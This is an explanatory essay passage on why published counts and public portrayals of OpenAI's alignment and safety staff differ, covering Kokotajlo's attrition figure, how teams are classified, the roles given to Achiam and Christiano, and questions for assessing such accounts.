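Published counts of safety staff differ mainly because they include different people. One of the best-known figures is that OpenAI lost almost half of its AGI safety staff in 2024. It comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune that August that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on issues related to AGI safety were left.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he was estimating part of this from outside. His category, "issues related to AGI safety", was also wider than alignment research because it can include governance, his own field, as well as technical work. Most importantly, he was following a particular group of people over time, so the 16 excludes anyone OpenAI hired in those months. The figure is evidence of an exodus, as he intended, but it does not count everyone working on safety at OpenAI in August 2024. The drop from 30 to 16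 therefore does not measure how much the company's effort had shrunk.

Which OpenAI teams count as alignment staff in 2026 depends on how the term is defined. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* role and the monitorability post are both in the Alignment department. The *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role is on a team that studies how future models might go wrong, but that team is in Safety Systems.

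| Team at OpenAI | "Alignment" as a word in its name | In the Alignment department | Alignment research as its main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CoT Monitorability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment Research | No | No | Yes |
| Mission Alignment, until early 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No |

Searching for the word "alignment" would include Achiam's team but miss two of the research teams, and counting the department would miss Misalignment Research. A count based on people's careers would leave out some of those now doing the work, because OpenAI tells applicants for a post in agent safety that they need no earlier experience in safety or alignment. Counting by task is the most sensible method, but only OpenAI knows how its staff divide their time.

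Public accounts can differ even on the size of a small team. Panda put Mission Alignment at six or seven people, while Platformer reported seven and did not make clear whether that included Achiam.

### The expert, the defector and the apologist

Public accounts tend to present alignment staff as one of a few familiar characters: the ignored expert who sees the danger, the defector who leaves and reveals what the company is hiding, or the company apologist who stays and explains why everything is under control. Real people have done each of these things, and the October 2026 letter from three dismissed researchers has elements of the first two.

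Public accounts have shown Achiam in different roles, though his views have not changed much. Leiphone's article presents him as an idealist whom the company pushed aside in favour of Dean Ball, a policy expert from Washington. At OpenAI's own event, he spoke enthusiastically about the benefits of AI. In testimony, he described his job as "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to TechYes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*. A few months later, he publicly agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism of the company. Headlines are too short to convey that a person can believe in an organisation's purpose and still think it is taking too many risks.

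Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI years before, fits the characters even less well. He joined its nonprofit board in September 2026 to serve on the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably. He added that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

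These characters all have a dramatic relationship with their employer, but most working days are routine. Alignment researchers repair graders, rerun tests that gave odd results, read transcripts and wait for computing time, while programme managers arrange meetings about this work. The work determines whether faults are found, but the public hears about it mostly from job advertisements because nobody resigns or sues over it. Some alignment staff do need courage, but focusing on these characters makes it seem like what they need most. Even a brave researcher cannot tell her managers whether a model is safe if her test is uninformative.

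### Questions to ask of an account

- What did the person actually work on? "Safety" may mean alignment, misuse, policy or the treatment of users, and a team's name may not settle it.
- Did the writer see the events, or hear about them? If five articles relay one interview, there is one source.
- Does any of it go against the writer's interest? A company that reports its own bad result, or a critic who credits a former employer, is easier to believe on that point.
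- Is there a particular decision in it, with a date, a model and a person who refused something? Without one, nobody can check the account or answer it.
- Could the person have stopped that decision, or only advised on it?
- If there is a number, who counted, whom did they include, and what happened to new recruits?
- What might a contract, a lawsuit or unvested shares have kept the writer from adding?
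- Has anything happened since that the writer predicted, or promised?
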